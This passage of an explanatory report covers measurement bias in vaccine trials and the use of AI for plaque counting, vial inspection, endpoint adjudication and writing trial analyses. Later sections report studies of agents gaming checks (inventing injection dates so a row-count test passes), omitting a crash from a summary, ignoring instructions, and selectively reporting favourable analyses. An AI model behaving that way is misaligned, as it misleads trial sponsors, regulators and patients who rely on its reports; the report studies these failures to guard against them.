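Laboratories also test control samples of known potency, but these may not reveal a bias this small. For dengue type 1, Merck's control averaged 7.35 log units, and the acceptance range runs from 7.11 to 7.59. If a new camera added 0.1 to every reading, the control would average 7.45, still inside the range. With the assay's usual scatter, only about one control in 25 would exceed the upper limit. To detect the bias, someone would have to notice that the control readings had been high for some time.

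### The Oxford–AstraZeneca half dose

In 2020, a measurement bias led researchers to give some volunteers in a COVID-19 vaccine trial about half the intended first dose. The case didn't involve AI, but it shows what can happen when two methods disagree and people trust the wrong one. *Safety and efficacy of the ChAdOx1 nCoV-19 vaccine (AZD1222) against SARS-CoV-2* (Voysey, Clemens and colleagues, 2021) explains how it happened.

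In its first trial, the University of Oxford measured the vaccine by spectrophotometry, which estimates the number of virus particles from how much ultraviolet light the liquid absorbs. For the next trial, a contract manufacturer supplied a batch that it had measured by quantitative PCR, which measures the virus's genetic material. A dose that contained 50 billion particles according to spectrophotometry contained only 22 billion according to PCR.

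The team consulted the UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), and chose the dose by spectrophotometry, which kept it consistent with the first trial. The team considered the dose safe and likely to produce an immune response whichever measurement was right. Volunteers then had milder side effects than expected, and the team discovered that an inactive ingredient was interfering with spectrophotometry. TRT World's *How Oxford’s Covid-19 vaccine went from leading the pack to trailing behind* (2020), which carries a Reuters investigation, identifies the ingredient as polysorbate 80, an emulsifier. BioPharma-Reporter's *What next for AstraZeneca's 'intriguing' half-dose COVID-19 vaccine?* (2020) quotes a statement from Oxford that there had been no problem with manufacturing the vaccine.

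The team concluded that PCR was more accurate and used it to set later doses at the full 50 billion particles. The MHRA reviewed and approved this correction. The team amended the trial protocol on 5 June 2020 and kept enrolling volunteers throughout. In South Africa, another 44 volunteers received a half dose because of variability in the test used to release the vaccine.

People involved later disagreed about whether this was a mistake. An AstraZeneca executive told Reuters that someone had measured the dose incorrectly, while Oxford's Adrian Hill denied that the researchers had given a half dose without knowing it. Voysey and colleagues' account supports part of each version. The team knew that the measurements disagreed and had discussed the dose with the regulator, but it relied on the wrong measurement. According to TRT World, the trial's own analysis plan described what happened as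 "a potency miscalculation".

The error also made the trial's results harder to interpret. Estimated efficacy was 90% in people who received the low dose first and 62% in those who received two full doses. But nobody in the low-dose group was over 55, and its members had waited a long time for their second dose, so the smaller first dose may not have caused the difference.

Repeating the spectrophotometry would not have revealed the bias, because the emulsifier would have affected every reading. The second method revealed a disagreement before dosing began, but it couldn't show which figure was right. *Accelerated and intensified manufacturing of an adenovirus‐vectored vaccine*, a later paper on making the same vaccine faster, describes avoiding the problem by measuring the purified product before adding polysorbate 80. When EMA (2021) assessed the vaccine, it found that different sites would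 use different versions of some tests, including the one for infectivity, and recommended a study to show that the versions gave comparable results. A manufacturer that uses a model to count plaques at one site and analysts at another needs the same kind of comparison.

### Automated inspection of filled vials

Image-reading software can also accept or reject individual vials. Manufacturers have to inspect every container of a sterile injectable product after filling and remove any with visible defects. According to *Science-Based Risk Assessment for the Categorization of Visual Inspection Defects*, they often then check a sample of the accepted containers against limits that depend on how serious each type of defect is.

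An inspection machine typically spins the vial, stops it and takes a series of pictures to identify objects that move while the glass stays still. Its settings determine what it can detect. *Comparing visual inspection methods for parenteral products in hospital pharmacy* describes a machine with a detection limit of 0.1 millimetres for most particles but 1 millimetre for fibres.

An inspection machine's false-reject rate is the share of good vials it rejects, and its missed-defect rate is the share of defective vials it accepts. IFPMA says conventional software often rejects many good vials and that deep learning can help reduce this, but it gives no figures for either error. *Intelligent Foreign Particle Inspection Machine for Injection Liquid Examination* reports an older test in which a neural-network machine detected 99.1% of 112 contaminated bottles, missing one. But skilled workers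 had picked out those bottles, so the test covered only particles that people could already see.

Reducing one type of error, missed defects or false rejects, can increase the other. In an invented batch of 100,000 vials, 500 are defective. A machine that misses 0.9% of defects and rejects 2% of good vials would let four or five defective vials through and discard 1,990 good ones. If new settings reduced the false-reject rate to 0.5% but raised the missed-defect rate to 3%, the manufacturer would save almost 1,500 good vials, but 15 defective ones would get through. A follow-up check of 300 accepted vials would have less than a 5% chance of including any of those 15.

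## How do AI errors change a trial's efficacy estimate?

An AI error in deciding who fell ill during a trial can change the efficacy estimate. Regulators and doctors apply that estimate to every lot, so the error can have a wider effect than one in a laboratory test, which can cause a single lot to wrongly pass or fail.

In the example trial, a volunteer reaches the endpoint by having a fever or cough and a positive swab. A model checks for this by picking out symptoms and their dates from records such as symptom diaries, clinic notes and test results, then comparing them with the definition. It usually produces a probability, which a cutoff turns into a yes or a no. As with the thresholds in plaque counting, a lower cutoff finds more true cases but also adds more false ones.

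### What missed cases and false cases do to the estimate

The share of a group that the model counts as cases depends on its sensitivity and its specificity:

observed risk = sensitivity × true risk + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true risk).

The first term is the true cases the model finds, and the second is the non-cases it wrongly counts as cases. The table applies the formula to the example vaccine, with true risks of 2.0% in controls and 0.4% in vaccinated people, and 10,000 volunteers in each group.

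| The model's errors | Controls counted as cases | Vaccinated people counted as cases | Estimated efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 40 | 80% |
| Sensitivity 90%, specificity 100% | 180 | 36 | 80% |
| Sensitivity 90%, specificity 99% | 278 | 136 | 51% |
| Specificity 100%, sensitivity 90% in controls and 70% in vaccinated people | 180 | 28 | 84% |

If the AI misses one case in ten, the efficacy estimate stays at 80% because both groups lose the same share of their cases. The 95% confidence interval widens slightly, from about 72–86% to 71–86%.

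The model's 99% specificity distorts the efficacy estimate far more than its 90% sensitivity, even though 99% sounds better. Among the controls, the model finds 180 of the 200 true cases but also counts 98 of the 9,800 non-cases as cases. Among the vaccinated, it finds 36 of the 40 true cases and wrongly counts about 100 of the 9,960 non-cases. The vaccine can't prevent false cases, so both groups get nearly equal numbers of them, which makes the groups look more alike than they are.

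False positives matter this much because the disease is rare, so there are many non-cases to misclassify. If the true risks were 20% and 4%, the same model would give an efficacy estimate of 76%.

The estimate also depends on whom the model judges. In the table, the model screens all 20,000 volunteers. If it judged only people who report symptoms, including 1,000 non-cases in each group, it would add ten false cases to each group instead of about 100, and the estimate would again be 76%. A specificity figure therefore means little without a description of the people or events it covers.

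A statistician who knew the model's sensitivity and specificity exactly could reverse the formula and recover the 80%. But a small error in the assumed specificity causes a large error in the corrected efficacy. In the 51% example, assuming a specificity of 99.3% instead of the true 99.0% gives a corrected efficacy of 68%, and assuming 98.7% gives 96%. Even a test on 1,000 known non-cases would not measure specificity precisely enough. If the model wrongly classified ten of them as cases, the 95% confidence interval for specificity would run from about 98.2% to 99.5%.

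Errors that differ between the groups can raise or lower the estimate. In the last row of the table, the model misses more cases among vaccinated people, so the vaccine looks better than it is. This could happen if the vaccine makes infections milder, leaving fewer symptoms for the model to detect. It could also happen if the records show who got the vaccine.

### How side effects can reveal who got the vaccine

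Vaccines often cause a fever or a sore arm in the first day or two. Suppose 60% of vaccinated volunteers report such a reaction, compared with 10% of controls. Someone who reports one has an 86% chance of having received the vaccine. A model that reads a volunteer's whole diary can use this information even without the list of who got which injection.

Ordinary training could lead the model to use the clue. In records from an earlier trial of an effective vaccine, cases would be less common among people with early reactions, because most of those people were vaccinated. A model trained on those records might learn that a case is less likely after a sore arm, and so require stronger evidence before counting one. Suppose it finds 90% of cases among people who had no reaction but only 60% among those who did. Its sensitivity would then be 87% in controls and 72% in vaccinated people, and the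 efficacy estimate would rise from 80% to 83%. A useless vaccine with the same side effects would appear to be 17% effective.

The simplest protection is to give the model only the necessary records. The example trial counts illnesses that start at least two weeks after the injection, so the team can remove earlier diary entries, along with antibody results and notes about side effects. The team can also finalize the model and its cutoff before anyone sees results by group. An independent statistician who holds the allocation list could train a second model to predict each person's group from the remaining records, using volunteers who never fell ill. If the predictions are better than chance, the records still contain clues about who is in which group.

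Milder illness in vaccinated people is harder to deal with, because the model needs the details of the illness to classify it. The team can at least have people adjudicate a random sample of records from each group, including some that the model rejected, and compare the model's error rates between the groups once the trial is over.

Studies that use human readers already take similar precautions. *Effect of 10-valent pneumococcal conjugate vaccine on the incidence of radiologically-confirmed pneumonia* compared chest X-rays of Kenyan children from before and after the country introduced the vaccine. The X-ray system went digital during the study, so readers could have guessed an image's date from its appearance. The researchers cropped the images to remove clues about the equipment and sent them to readers in batches of 100, drawn at random from both periods. Even after cropping, a model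 might still pick up differences in texture between scanned films and digital images.

### Chest X-rays in pneumococcal vaccine trials

Pneumococcal vaccines protect against a bacterium that commonly causes pneumonia. No practical test reliably shows which germ caused a child's pneumonia, so trials often count cases by chest X-ray. The World Health Organization (WHO) defines the endpoint as either fluid around the lung or consolidation, which is a dense area where fluid or other material has filled part of the lung. The definition favours specificity over sensitivity because WHO's experts designed it for vaccine trials, not for treating individual children, according to *Preliminary report from the World Health Organisation Chest Radiography in Epidemiological Studies*.

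Results from these trials show how much specificity matters. *Deep learning for classification of pediatric chest radiographs by WHO's standardized methodology* (Chen, Roberts and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial in which estimated efficacy was 20.5% when radiologists read the X-rays at the point of care, and 30.3% when researchers re-read them by the WHO method.

Researchers in South Africa made the endpoint stricter by adding blood tests. *Use of Procalcitonin and C-Reactive Protein to Evaluate Vaccine Efficacy against Pneumonia* reports that efficacy was 21% by X-ray alone among children without HIV who had given blood samples. It was 38% when a case also needed a high level of C-reactive protein, 46% with a high level of procalcitonin, and 64% with both. These substances tend to rise in bacterial infections, so requiring high levels probably excluded many pneumonias that the vaccine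 could not prevent. Such cases dilute the estimate just as false positives do. The stricter definitions also left fewer cases, so the 64% estimate is less certain.

Human readers often disagree about the endpoint. *Chest radiograph reading panel performance in a Bangladesh pneumococcal vaccine effectiveness study* describes eight physicians who read 9,723 X-rays without seeing any other data. The first two readers agreed on whether the endpoint was present in 79% of the interpretable images, but they would often have agreed by chance because most images did not show the endpoint. Kappa, which corrects for this and runs from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.35. Further readers settled the disagreements. *Effectiveness of the 10-valent pneumococcal conjugate vaccine against radiographic pneumonia among children* reports that an expert who re-read 1,652 of the images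 as a check agreed with the panel's result on 92.9% of them.

Chen and colleagues, a team from Merck and two research institutions, trained a model to apply the WHO definition. They started with 224,316 X-rays, nearly all of adults, and then used 4,172 images of children in hospital with severe pneumonia in seven African and Asian countries. At least two people had read each of the children's images, and arbitrators had settled disagreements. The team left out images that the readers had judged uninterpretable, about 10% of the set, but a real trial would need a rule for handling them.

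The model scored an AUC of 0.977 on 410 images that WHO had published as examples, meaning that 97.7% of the time it would rank a randomly chosen image with the endpoint above one without it. Its AUC was 0.928 on images held back from the children's set. Models usually do worse on images from a new source, but 79% of the WHO images were easy ones on which most readers agreed.

Sensitivity was 95.3% and specificity 95.5% on those easy images, but they fell to 76.7% and 76.9% on the images that readers had disagreed on. Suppose a trial's endpoint is truly present in 200 control children and 140 vaccinated ones, so the true efficacy is 30%, and each group also has 800 X-rays without it. The estimated efficacy would be 25% if all the images were easy and 14% if all were hard.

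These figures depend on the cutoff. Chen and colleagues chose the one with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, which weights the two equally. A vaccine trial would usually do better with a stricter cutoff. If that lowered sensitivity to 80% but raised specificity to 99%, the estimate in this example would be 29%, although the trial would detect fewer true cases.

On 150 images so difficult that the arbitrators had to discuss them, the model came closer to the final decision than the individual human readings did. But a version trained only on images with clear answers matched the final decision on just 60% of 1,062 disputed images.

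Two radiologists who reviewed some of the model's errors found that it tended to miss consolidation next to the heart or a shoulder blade, and to give false positives on underexposed images. A badly adjusted X-ray machine at one trial site could therefore add false cases to both groups.

A model can also fail on patients unlike those it was trained on. *Optimising computer aided detection to identify intra-thoracic tuberculosis on chest x-ray* tested CAD4TB on South African children, although the software was developed to find tuberculosis in adults. Its AUC was 0.58, little better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Further training on children's X-rays raised the AUC to 0.72. In *Contribution of artificial intelligence to the imaging diagnosis of pediatric pulmonary tuberculosis*, a version of the same software detected tuberculosis in only 34% of the children whom doctors had diagnosed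 with it under national criteria.

### Language models as adjudicators

Many endpoints require someone to read pages of medical notes, and researchers have begun testing language models for this work. The main tests have been in heart disease. *Automating Adjudication of Cardiovascular Events Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes a two-stage design for classifying deaths. A language model first extracts the relevant facts from the records. It then generates several lines of reasoning and follows the adjudication committee's guidelines to classify the death as cardiovascular or not.

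In *Adaptive AI for Cardiovascular Event Adjudication* (2026), Vemulapalli, Pena Guerra and colleagues developed a system called ADAPT-CEC on one trial, then used 20 suspected events for each type of endpoint to adapt it to another trial, EUCLID. They compared three approaches with the human decisions on 13,885 suspected events. In the hybrid approach, people decided the 30% of events the system was least certain about.

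| Who or what decided | Endpoints correctly classified | Non-endpoints correctly classified | Hazard ratio in the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human adjudicators | Reference | Reference | 1.02 |
| ADAPT-CEC alone | 86.4% | 99.4% | 0.98 |
| ADAPT-CEC with people deciding uncertain events | 95.6% | 99.6% | 1.04 |
| GPT-4, a general language model | 76.3% | 99.8% | 1.06 |

The hazard ratio compares how quickly events occur in the two groups, and a ratio of 1 means no difference. All four ratios were close to 1. The percentages for non-endpoints describe suspected events that turned out not to count, so they don't show what would happen if the system screened every participant in a vaccine trial.

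Marti-Castellote, Badrouchi and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's o1-mini to adjudicate cardiovascular events in a trial of 5,661 heart attack patients (*Using Artificial Intelligence to Adjudicate Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events in Clinical Trials*). A second model rated the confidence level for each decision.

| Suspected event | Number | Confident decisions | Agreement with the committee when confident | Agreement overall |
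|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 455 | 69% | 97% | 86% |
| Heart attack | 659 | 46% | 89% | 76% |
| Stroke | 167 | 81% | 88% | 84% |

If people reviewed only the AI system's uncertain decisions, they would still have to check 529 of the 1,281 events and would miss about 60 confident decisions that differed from the committee's. The estimated treatment effect hardly changed, with a hazard ratio of 0.91 from the AI system's decisions and 0.90 from the committee's.

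Neither trial is a demanding test for vaccine work, because the two groups in each had similar risks. When risks are similar, errors that affect both groups equally can barely change the risk ratio. With true risks of 2.0% and 1.8%, the ratio is 0.90, and a model with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would produce a ratio of 0.94. The same model lowered the example vaccine's estimated efficacy from 80% to 51%.

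A model's disagreement with an adjudication committee doesn't prove that the model was wrong. *Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials* (2024) notes that it is unclear whether central adjudication by people makes estimates of a treatment's effect more accurate.

*A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows two problems that average accuracy can hide. The researchers used 1,046 recorded interviews from a Chinese trial of heart scans. They trained a model to answer five questions from the transcripts, such as whether the participant had died, gone into hospital or taken medication. Three experienced follow-up staff set the reference answers. The model's overall sensitivity was 97.5% and its overall specificity was 95.0%.

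A commercial model can change while a trial is running. Shi and colleagues ran GPT-4 on the same hospital's interviews on three dates. Its specificity was 90.8% in September 2023, 80.8% in January 2024 and 97.5% in April 2025, which correspond to 92, 192 and 25 false positives for every 1,000 true "no" answers. If a vaccine trial switched versions halfway through, its case count could jump with no change in the rate of disease.

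A model can also be equally accurate in both groups overall but differ in accuracy between them on a particular question. Shi and colleagues' model agreed with the reference on 93.4% of answers in one group and 93.9% in the other. But on the question about medication, the odds of agreement differed between the groups by a factor of 2.8 after adjustment for other characteristics. Shi and colleagues examined many characteristics, so chance could explain this difference. Still, a vaccine trial should compare error rates by group for the endpoint and not rely on an average across several questions.

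Anyone who adjudicates vaccine cases would recognize some of the mistakes. The model sometimes counted surgery from before the trial as a new event. In a vaccine trial, it might similarly count a cough that began before the injection. The speech recognition software also mistranscribed a Chinese word as "dead", and the model recorded a death even though the rest of the conversation contradicted it.

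The interviews were also a poor source of information about the heart procedure that the trial was counting. Participants might not know its name, so staff asked about "surgery". Shi and colleagues compared the answers with the committee's decisions, which drew on medical records. The model agreed with the committee on only 53.2%, and the human reference on 56.4%. A better model would not have fixed this, because the information wasn't in the interviews.

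### What regulators accepted for liver biopsies

The closest regulatory precedent is AIM-NASH, the biopsy tool that EMA qualified in 2025. It scores samples from people with MASH, a disease in which fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring. Pathologists often disagree about these scores, so trials commonly use two central readers and a third to break ties.

EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) accepts the AI tool as an aid to a single central pathologist. Phase II and III trials can use it to decide who may enrol and to assess outcomes, including the primary endpoint. The images must come from the scanner specified in the opinion.

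The pathologist first confirms that the sample is good enough to score and looks for anything else of note. The tool scores fat, inflammation, swollen liver cells and scarring, and the pathologist accepts or rejects each score separately. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) qualified the same tool in December 2025. It says pathologists must review the whole image as well as the scores and remain fully responsible for the final interpretation (FDA, 2025).

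The tool was trained on more than 100,000 annotations by 59 pathologists, covering over 5,000 biopsies from nine trials, according to EMA. To validate it, the developer, PathAI, measured how closely the tool and individual pathologists each agreed with a reference panel of two readers and an arbitrator, using limits set in advance for how much worse the tool could be. When tested under its intended conditions of use, the tool stayed within those limits on fat and scarring. It did better than individual pathologists on inflammation and swollen cells, the two features on which pathologists disagree most.

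The qualification covers only the current version, which PathAI has locked so that it no longer learns from new data. EMA says a major change might require a new qualification. If a company uses a version with minor changes, it has to document them when it applies for a medicine's authorisation. A trial that locked its model in this way would avoid the kind of drift that Shi and colleagues found in GPT-4.

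A vaccine developer could propose an X-ray reader on similar terms, but would need stronger evidence about false positives. Everyone in a MASH trial has the disease, and the tool grades its severity. In the example vaccine trial, at least 98% of volunteers in each group never become cases. A model could agree with experts as well as another expert does and still wrongly count 1% of those volunteers as cases, which is enough to lower the efficacy estimate from 80% to 51%.

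## What goes wrong when a language model writes the analysis?

Programs turn a trial's list of cases into an efficacy estimate. A mistake in one of these programs can make the estimate wrong even if every case on the list is correct. Language models and agents can now write these programs.

### From raw records to the study report

Programmers first arrange the raw records into standard tables, such as one for injections and another for swabs. They then use these tables to build analysis datasets (ADaM datasets), which hold what the statistician needs, such as each volunteer's group and whether and when they became a case. A written specification defines every column. Other programs then calculate efficacy and produce the tables and figures, and a writer describes the results in the study report. The calculations follow the statistical analysis plan, which the team finalizes before unblinding.

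Language models can take over any of these steps. *Friction to Flow* (Attri and Becker, 2026) describes a system from the software company SAS Institute that turns raw data into finished tables. Staff at several vaccine makers have built tools for the middle steps. *Utilizing AI for Automated Conversion of ADaM Specifications to R Code* (Ehmann and Offenbecker, GSK) describes a tool that uses a language model to turn the specification into the program that builds the dataset. *From Document to Derivation* (D and Biju, Pfizer in India) describes a tool that generates code for endpoints from study documents.

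These are developers' accounts of their own tools, and GSK's case studies use synthetic examples. *VITAL* (2026), a proposed framework for validating agents in drug development, found so little research on agents in clinical development that it had to draw on related fields. The experiments below tested models on subjects other than vaccine trials, including eye disease, drug comparisons and social surveys.

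### Code that runs but gives the wrong answer

Earlier tests often measured whether the code ran. *BioDSA-1K* (2025) gave models hypotheses from published biomedical studies to test, and *Benchmarking large language models for predictive modeling in biomedical research* gave them prediction tasks in reproductive health. *Coding Clinical R with Confidence* (2026), a presentation by the company Intego, scored the quality of clinical-trial code in R, a statistical programming language. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) went further in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, following an agent from the plan to the written summary.

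| Test | Task | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BioDSA-1K* | Testing published hypotheses | Agents, and models that wrote code in one step | 85–87% of the agents' programs ran, against 58–77% of the others |
| *Benchmarking large language models for predictive modeling in biomedical research* | Four prediction tasks | o3-mini-high, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini | R code succeeded in 14 of 16 attempts, Python code in 7 of 16 |
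| *Coding Clinical R with Confidence* | One summary of changes since the start of a trial | gpt-oss-20b | 4 points out of 21 alone, 13 or 14 with reference material |
| Wu and colleagues | Analysing the records of 7,802 eyes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 of 18 analyses finished, but five gave a wrong main hazard ratio |

Newer models have replaced all of those named in the table, and getting code to run is no longer the main difficulty. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers about AI, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and completed all the engineering, although the researchers had to fix one bug in the agent software. The papers' authors graded the results and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They criticized the choice of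 data and experiments, and found that the conclusions did not follow from the evidence. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in similar ways.

The agents ignored explicit instructions, including a page limit, and responded to criticism of their designs by adding caveats instead of changing the designs. Either habit could cause trouble in a vaccine trial, although a trial addresses a much narrower question. Two papers are also a small sample, the graders knew that an AI had written the work, and Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol now have successors.

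Wu and colleagues' test is closer to trial work. They used data from a published study of people treated for an eye disease, for which they already had a validated program and its results. The agent wrote and carried out its own analysis plan in nine runs and received a plan in nine others. Five runs gave a wrong hazard ratio for the effect of starting vision on later recovery, between 1.22 and 1.33 instead of 1.43. The programs ran normally, so there was no warning of these errors.

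### Invented results and references

A language model can write a number that no program calculated. In the example trial, the draft report might state that none of the 412 volunteers over 75 had a serious reaction, even though no table included a count of people over 75. The model might also justify an antibody threshold by citing a paper that does not exist.

The available error rates come from clinical notes. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study by Asgari and colleagues, who checked 12,999 sentences and found that 1.47% contained something with no basis in the source. Clinicians judged 44% of these errors serious enough to affect a patient's diagnosis or care. At the same rates, a 500-sentence study report would contain about seven such errors, about three of them serious.

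Language models may omit information more often than they invent it. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* reports that a 2026 study of Gemini 2.5 Pro by Grolleau and colleagues found invented information in two of 100 clinical summaries and omissions in 25.

In Wu and colleagues' test, the agent nearly always copied numbers correctly from its own output into the text, but its interpretations were less reliable. In one run, it reported that one drug was better than another for an outcome on which the original study had found no difference. In another, a coding error reversed an effect, and the agent described the result as a paradox.

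### Lost participants and wrong dates

Programs combine tables with a join, which matches rows that share a volunteer number. An inner join keeps only the people who appear in both tables. Suppose a model uses one to combine the list of 20,000 volunteers with the swab results, and only 1,200 controls and 1,040 vaccinated people ever had a swab. Everyone else disappears, and

efficacy = 1 − (40 ÷ 1,040) ÷ (200 ÷ 1,200) = 77%,

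instead of 80%. The case counts of 200 and 40 are still correct, so a reviewer who checks only those will find nothing wrong.

A specification may not explain how the tables fit together, which an experienced programmer would know. Ehmann and Offenbecker therefore tell the model which columns to match. They also found that the model struggled with derived records, such as an extra row holding the average of several measurements.

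Comparing a program with a reference answer may not show which is correct, because the reference can have the same fault. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) found a test for AI agents whose official solution silently dropped some of the genes, a step not mentioned in the instructions.

The model's code can also count cases from the wrong date. The example trial excludes illnesses in the first two weeks after the injection because the vaccine needs time to work. Suppose 30 people in each group fall ill in those two weeks. A program that starts counting on the day of the injection would count 230 cases among controls and 70 among vaccinated people, and the calculated efficacy would fall to 70%.

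A smaller mistake is to write "more than 14 days" instead of "at least 14 days". In the example this would lose only one day's cases, but it matters more when many records fall exactly on the boundary. Wu and colleagues' agent made this kind of mistake in seven of the nine runs where it wrote its own plan, and each time it dropped the same 184 of 5,978 eyes. Getting the same number from a second run would therefore not have shown that the analysis was correct.

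In Intego's test, the model was supposed to summarize how measurements had changed since the start of the trial. Without reference material, it also included 59 rows from the start, where the change is zero by definition. The same mistake could make a vaccine look weaker than it is. If each person gave one blood sample before the injection and one after, and antibodies rose 100-fold, averaging both rows on a logarithmic scale would show only a 10-fold rise.

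### Necessary steps that the model leaves out

Trials often summarize efficacy with a single hazard ratio, which assumes that the vaccine reduces the rate of disease by the same proportion throughout. Suppose the example trial had 100 control cases and 10 vaccinated cases in its first half, then 100 and 30 in its second. Efficacy fell from 90% to 70%. A program that never checks the assumption would report only the overall 80%, and a reader might not realize that protection was fading.

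The agent did not test this assumption in any of Wu and colleagues' original runs and mentioned it in only one, even though several variables in the data violated it. The published program had not dealt with the problem either. The agent could run diagnostic tests but usually needed someone who knew to ask for them. When the researchers later did so, it ran them in 17 of 18 runs.

### Programs that change to pass a test

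Automatic checks help only if the program passes them for the right reason. Suppose a check requires 20,000 rows in the analysis dataset, and the program produces 19,700 because 300 volunteers have no recorded injection date. An agent told to fix the failure might use each person's enrolment date instead. The check would then pass, but the dataset would contain 300 invented injection dates, some for people who were never injected.

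*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) shows that, in theory, a program could reproduce the right decision on every stored test dataset and declare success on every other dataset it received. It would pass the test but have a false-positive rate of 100% in use.

There is little evidence of agents hiding or misrepresenting results in clinical analysis. In one of Wu and colleagues' runs, the agent's program crashed, and the agent's summary described a corrected rerun without mentioning the crash. Kirgis and colleagues looked for hidden or misrepresented results in their agents' code and logs and found no significant cases. Their agents tended to drop attractive claims when the evidence went against those claims.

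### Results that change with the model

Updating the model can change the analysis without anyone intending it. Suppose one version writes the program for the interim analysis, which dates each illness from its first symptom. A newer version writes the program for the final analysis, which dates each illness from the swab, three days later on average. The final analysis then includes some illnesses that began before day 14, when counting starts. If this adds six cases to each group, efficacy falls from 80% to 78%, and a reader comparing the two analyses might think that protection had weakened.

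Sun and colleagues cite an experiment in which replacing Claude Sonnet 3.5 with Claude Haiku 3.5, a smaller model, raised an agent's false-positive rate on one benchmark from 8.2% to 78.0%, against a target of 10%. Both models are now old, but Sun and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5.5 in their own experiment. It proposed ten successive updates to an agent that decided whether a test drug reached the bloodstream in the same way as a reference drug. When the researchers accepted every update, the false-positive rate reached 9.8%, against a target of 5%.

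They then tested each update before use on newly simulated studies in which the drugs were not equivalent. This kept the rate at or below 4.5% and preserved 82% of the statistical power that the best valid updates could achieve. But the simulations have to resemble the real study, so a vaccine developer would need to simulate features such as missed visits and uneven infection rates.

*ChatGPT as a Tool for Biostatisticians* reports that results varied widely between runs of a meta-analysis, even without a model update, and that some runs were completely wrong. The programming language also matters, because R and Python often have different default settings for the same statistical method (*Fisher-R1*, 2026). In one of Wu and colleagues' runs, the agent used Python and split the follow-up time into 83,088 rows instead of 35,949. A measure of how well the statistical model predicted outcomes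 rose from 0.749 to 0.867, so the faulty analysis looked better than the correct one.

### How an agent can find the result someone wants

Some choices have no single right answer. *Vaccine Efficacy Estimands Implied by Common Estimators* (2026) describes how "vaccine efficacy" can refer to several effects, such as protection among everyone in a population or only among people exposed to the infection. A trial team must also decide whether to include volunteers who broke the protocol, which illnesses to count, and when to start counting them.

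Suppose the example vaccine does nothing, and an agent can choose between two populations, two starting dates, two definitions of illness and three age ranges. That makes 24 possible analyses, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. If they were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 71%. They overlap, so the real chance is lower, but still above 5%. If the agent reports only the analysis with the most favorable result, its report can mislead readers even if the method it describes is sound.

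In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four agents simulated data with no true effects and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". The agents reported a statistically significant result between 54% (Claude Opus 5.5) and 98% of the time, with GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%. A single analysis chosen in advance would do so about 5% of the time. These are recent models, but the request encouraged them to search for a finding, which a trial sponsor's instructions should not do.

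The agents sometimes tried to correct for having run many analyses, but this did not solve the problem because the data had already influenced which analyses they ran. Gunsilius and colleagues instead rerun the agent on parts of the data. They compare how often it picks the same analysis when the result looks favourable with how often it picks that analysis overall. If the first rate is twice the second, a reported P-value of 0.03 corresponds to about 0.06. In simulations, this correction brought the false-positive rate close to 5%.

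An agent may search for a result that fits its assigned belief without being told to. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 opposing beliefs about four questions, such as whether coffee is good for health, and told them all to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 analyses and chose one to report. The two sides' results were nearly identical at first, diverged as the agents saw more output, and diverged further when the agents chose what to report. On a question about immigration, the gap between the two sides was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. Scrambling the data to remove any real relationship left a smaller gap.

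Reviewers struggled to spot a problem from the reported methods. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the 160 analyses, and at least two of three human experts found none in 31 of the 40 they checked. Each analysis had been chosen from a set of 100, and the reviewers saw a summary of the chosen one, which may well have been sound, but not the other 99. Each set cost about $1.68 and took 15 minutes to run, so a sponsor could afford to run thousands.

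Agents can also follow a published analysis closely. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 reached the original conclusion in 95% of studies, compared with 83% for human reanalysts. Matching a published conclusion does not show that it is right, and the human reanalysts may have made different but reasonable choices. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues, 2026), an agent reproduced 77.4% of 2,190 claims from cancer-registry studies, then tested whether other defensible choices would change the findings. A vaccine sponsor could use an agent this way to test how much the 80% figure depends on particular choices, as long as the sponsor reported all the results.

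### What an analysis plan prevents, and what it leaves open

If the team fixes the whole analysis before unblinding, nobody can pick the one that makes the vaccine look best. Gunsilius and colleagues say that full pre-specification would avoid the selection they measured, but would also remove much of the flexibility that makes agents useful. Losing that flexibility matters little in the main analysis of a vaccine trial.

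*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) is not a vaccine trial, but it shows what an analysis plan can settle. It followed an international guideline on trial statistics and specified the main outcome, how to account for people who withdrew, the population to analyse (everyone randomly assigned), the statistical test and the 5% significance level. A plan for the example vaccine would need similar detail, and vague wording is riskier when a language model writes the analysis.

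| Decision | Wording that leaves a choice | Wording that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to include | Eligible volunteers | Everyone randomly assigned, in their assigned group |
| When to start counting | After vaccination | Symptoms that start 14 or more days after the injection |
| Missing swabs | Handle appropriately | Count as non-cases, then repeat the analysis counting them as cases |
| What counts as success | Assess whether the vaccine works | The lower end of the 95% confidence interval is above 30% |
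| Software | Standard software | A named language, package version and, if used, model version |

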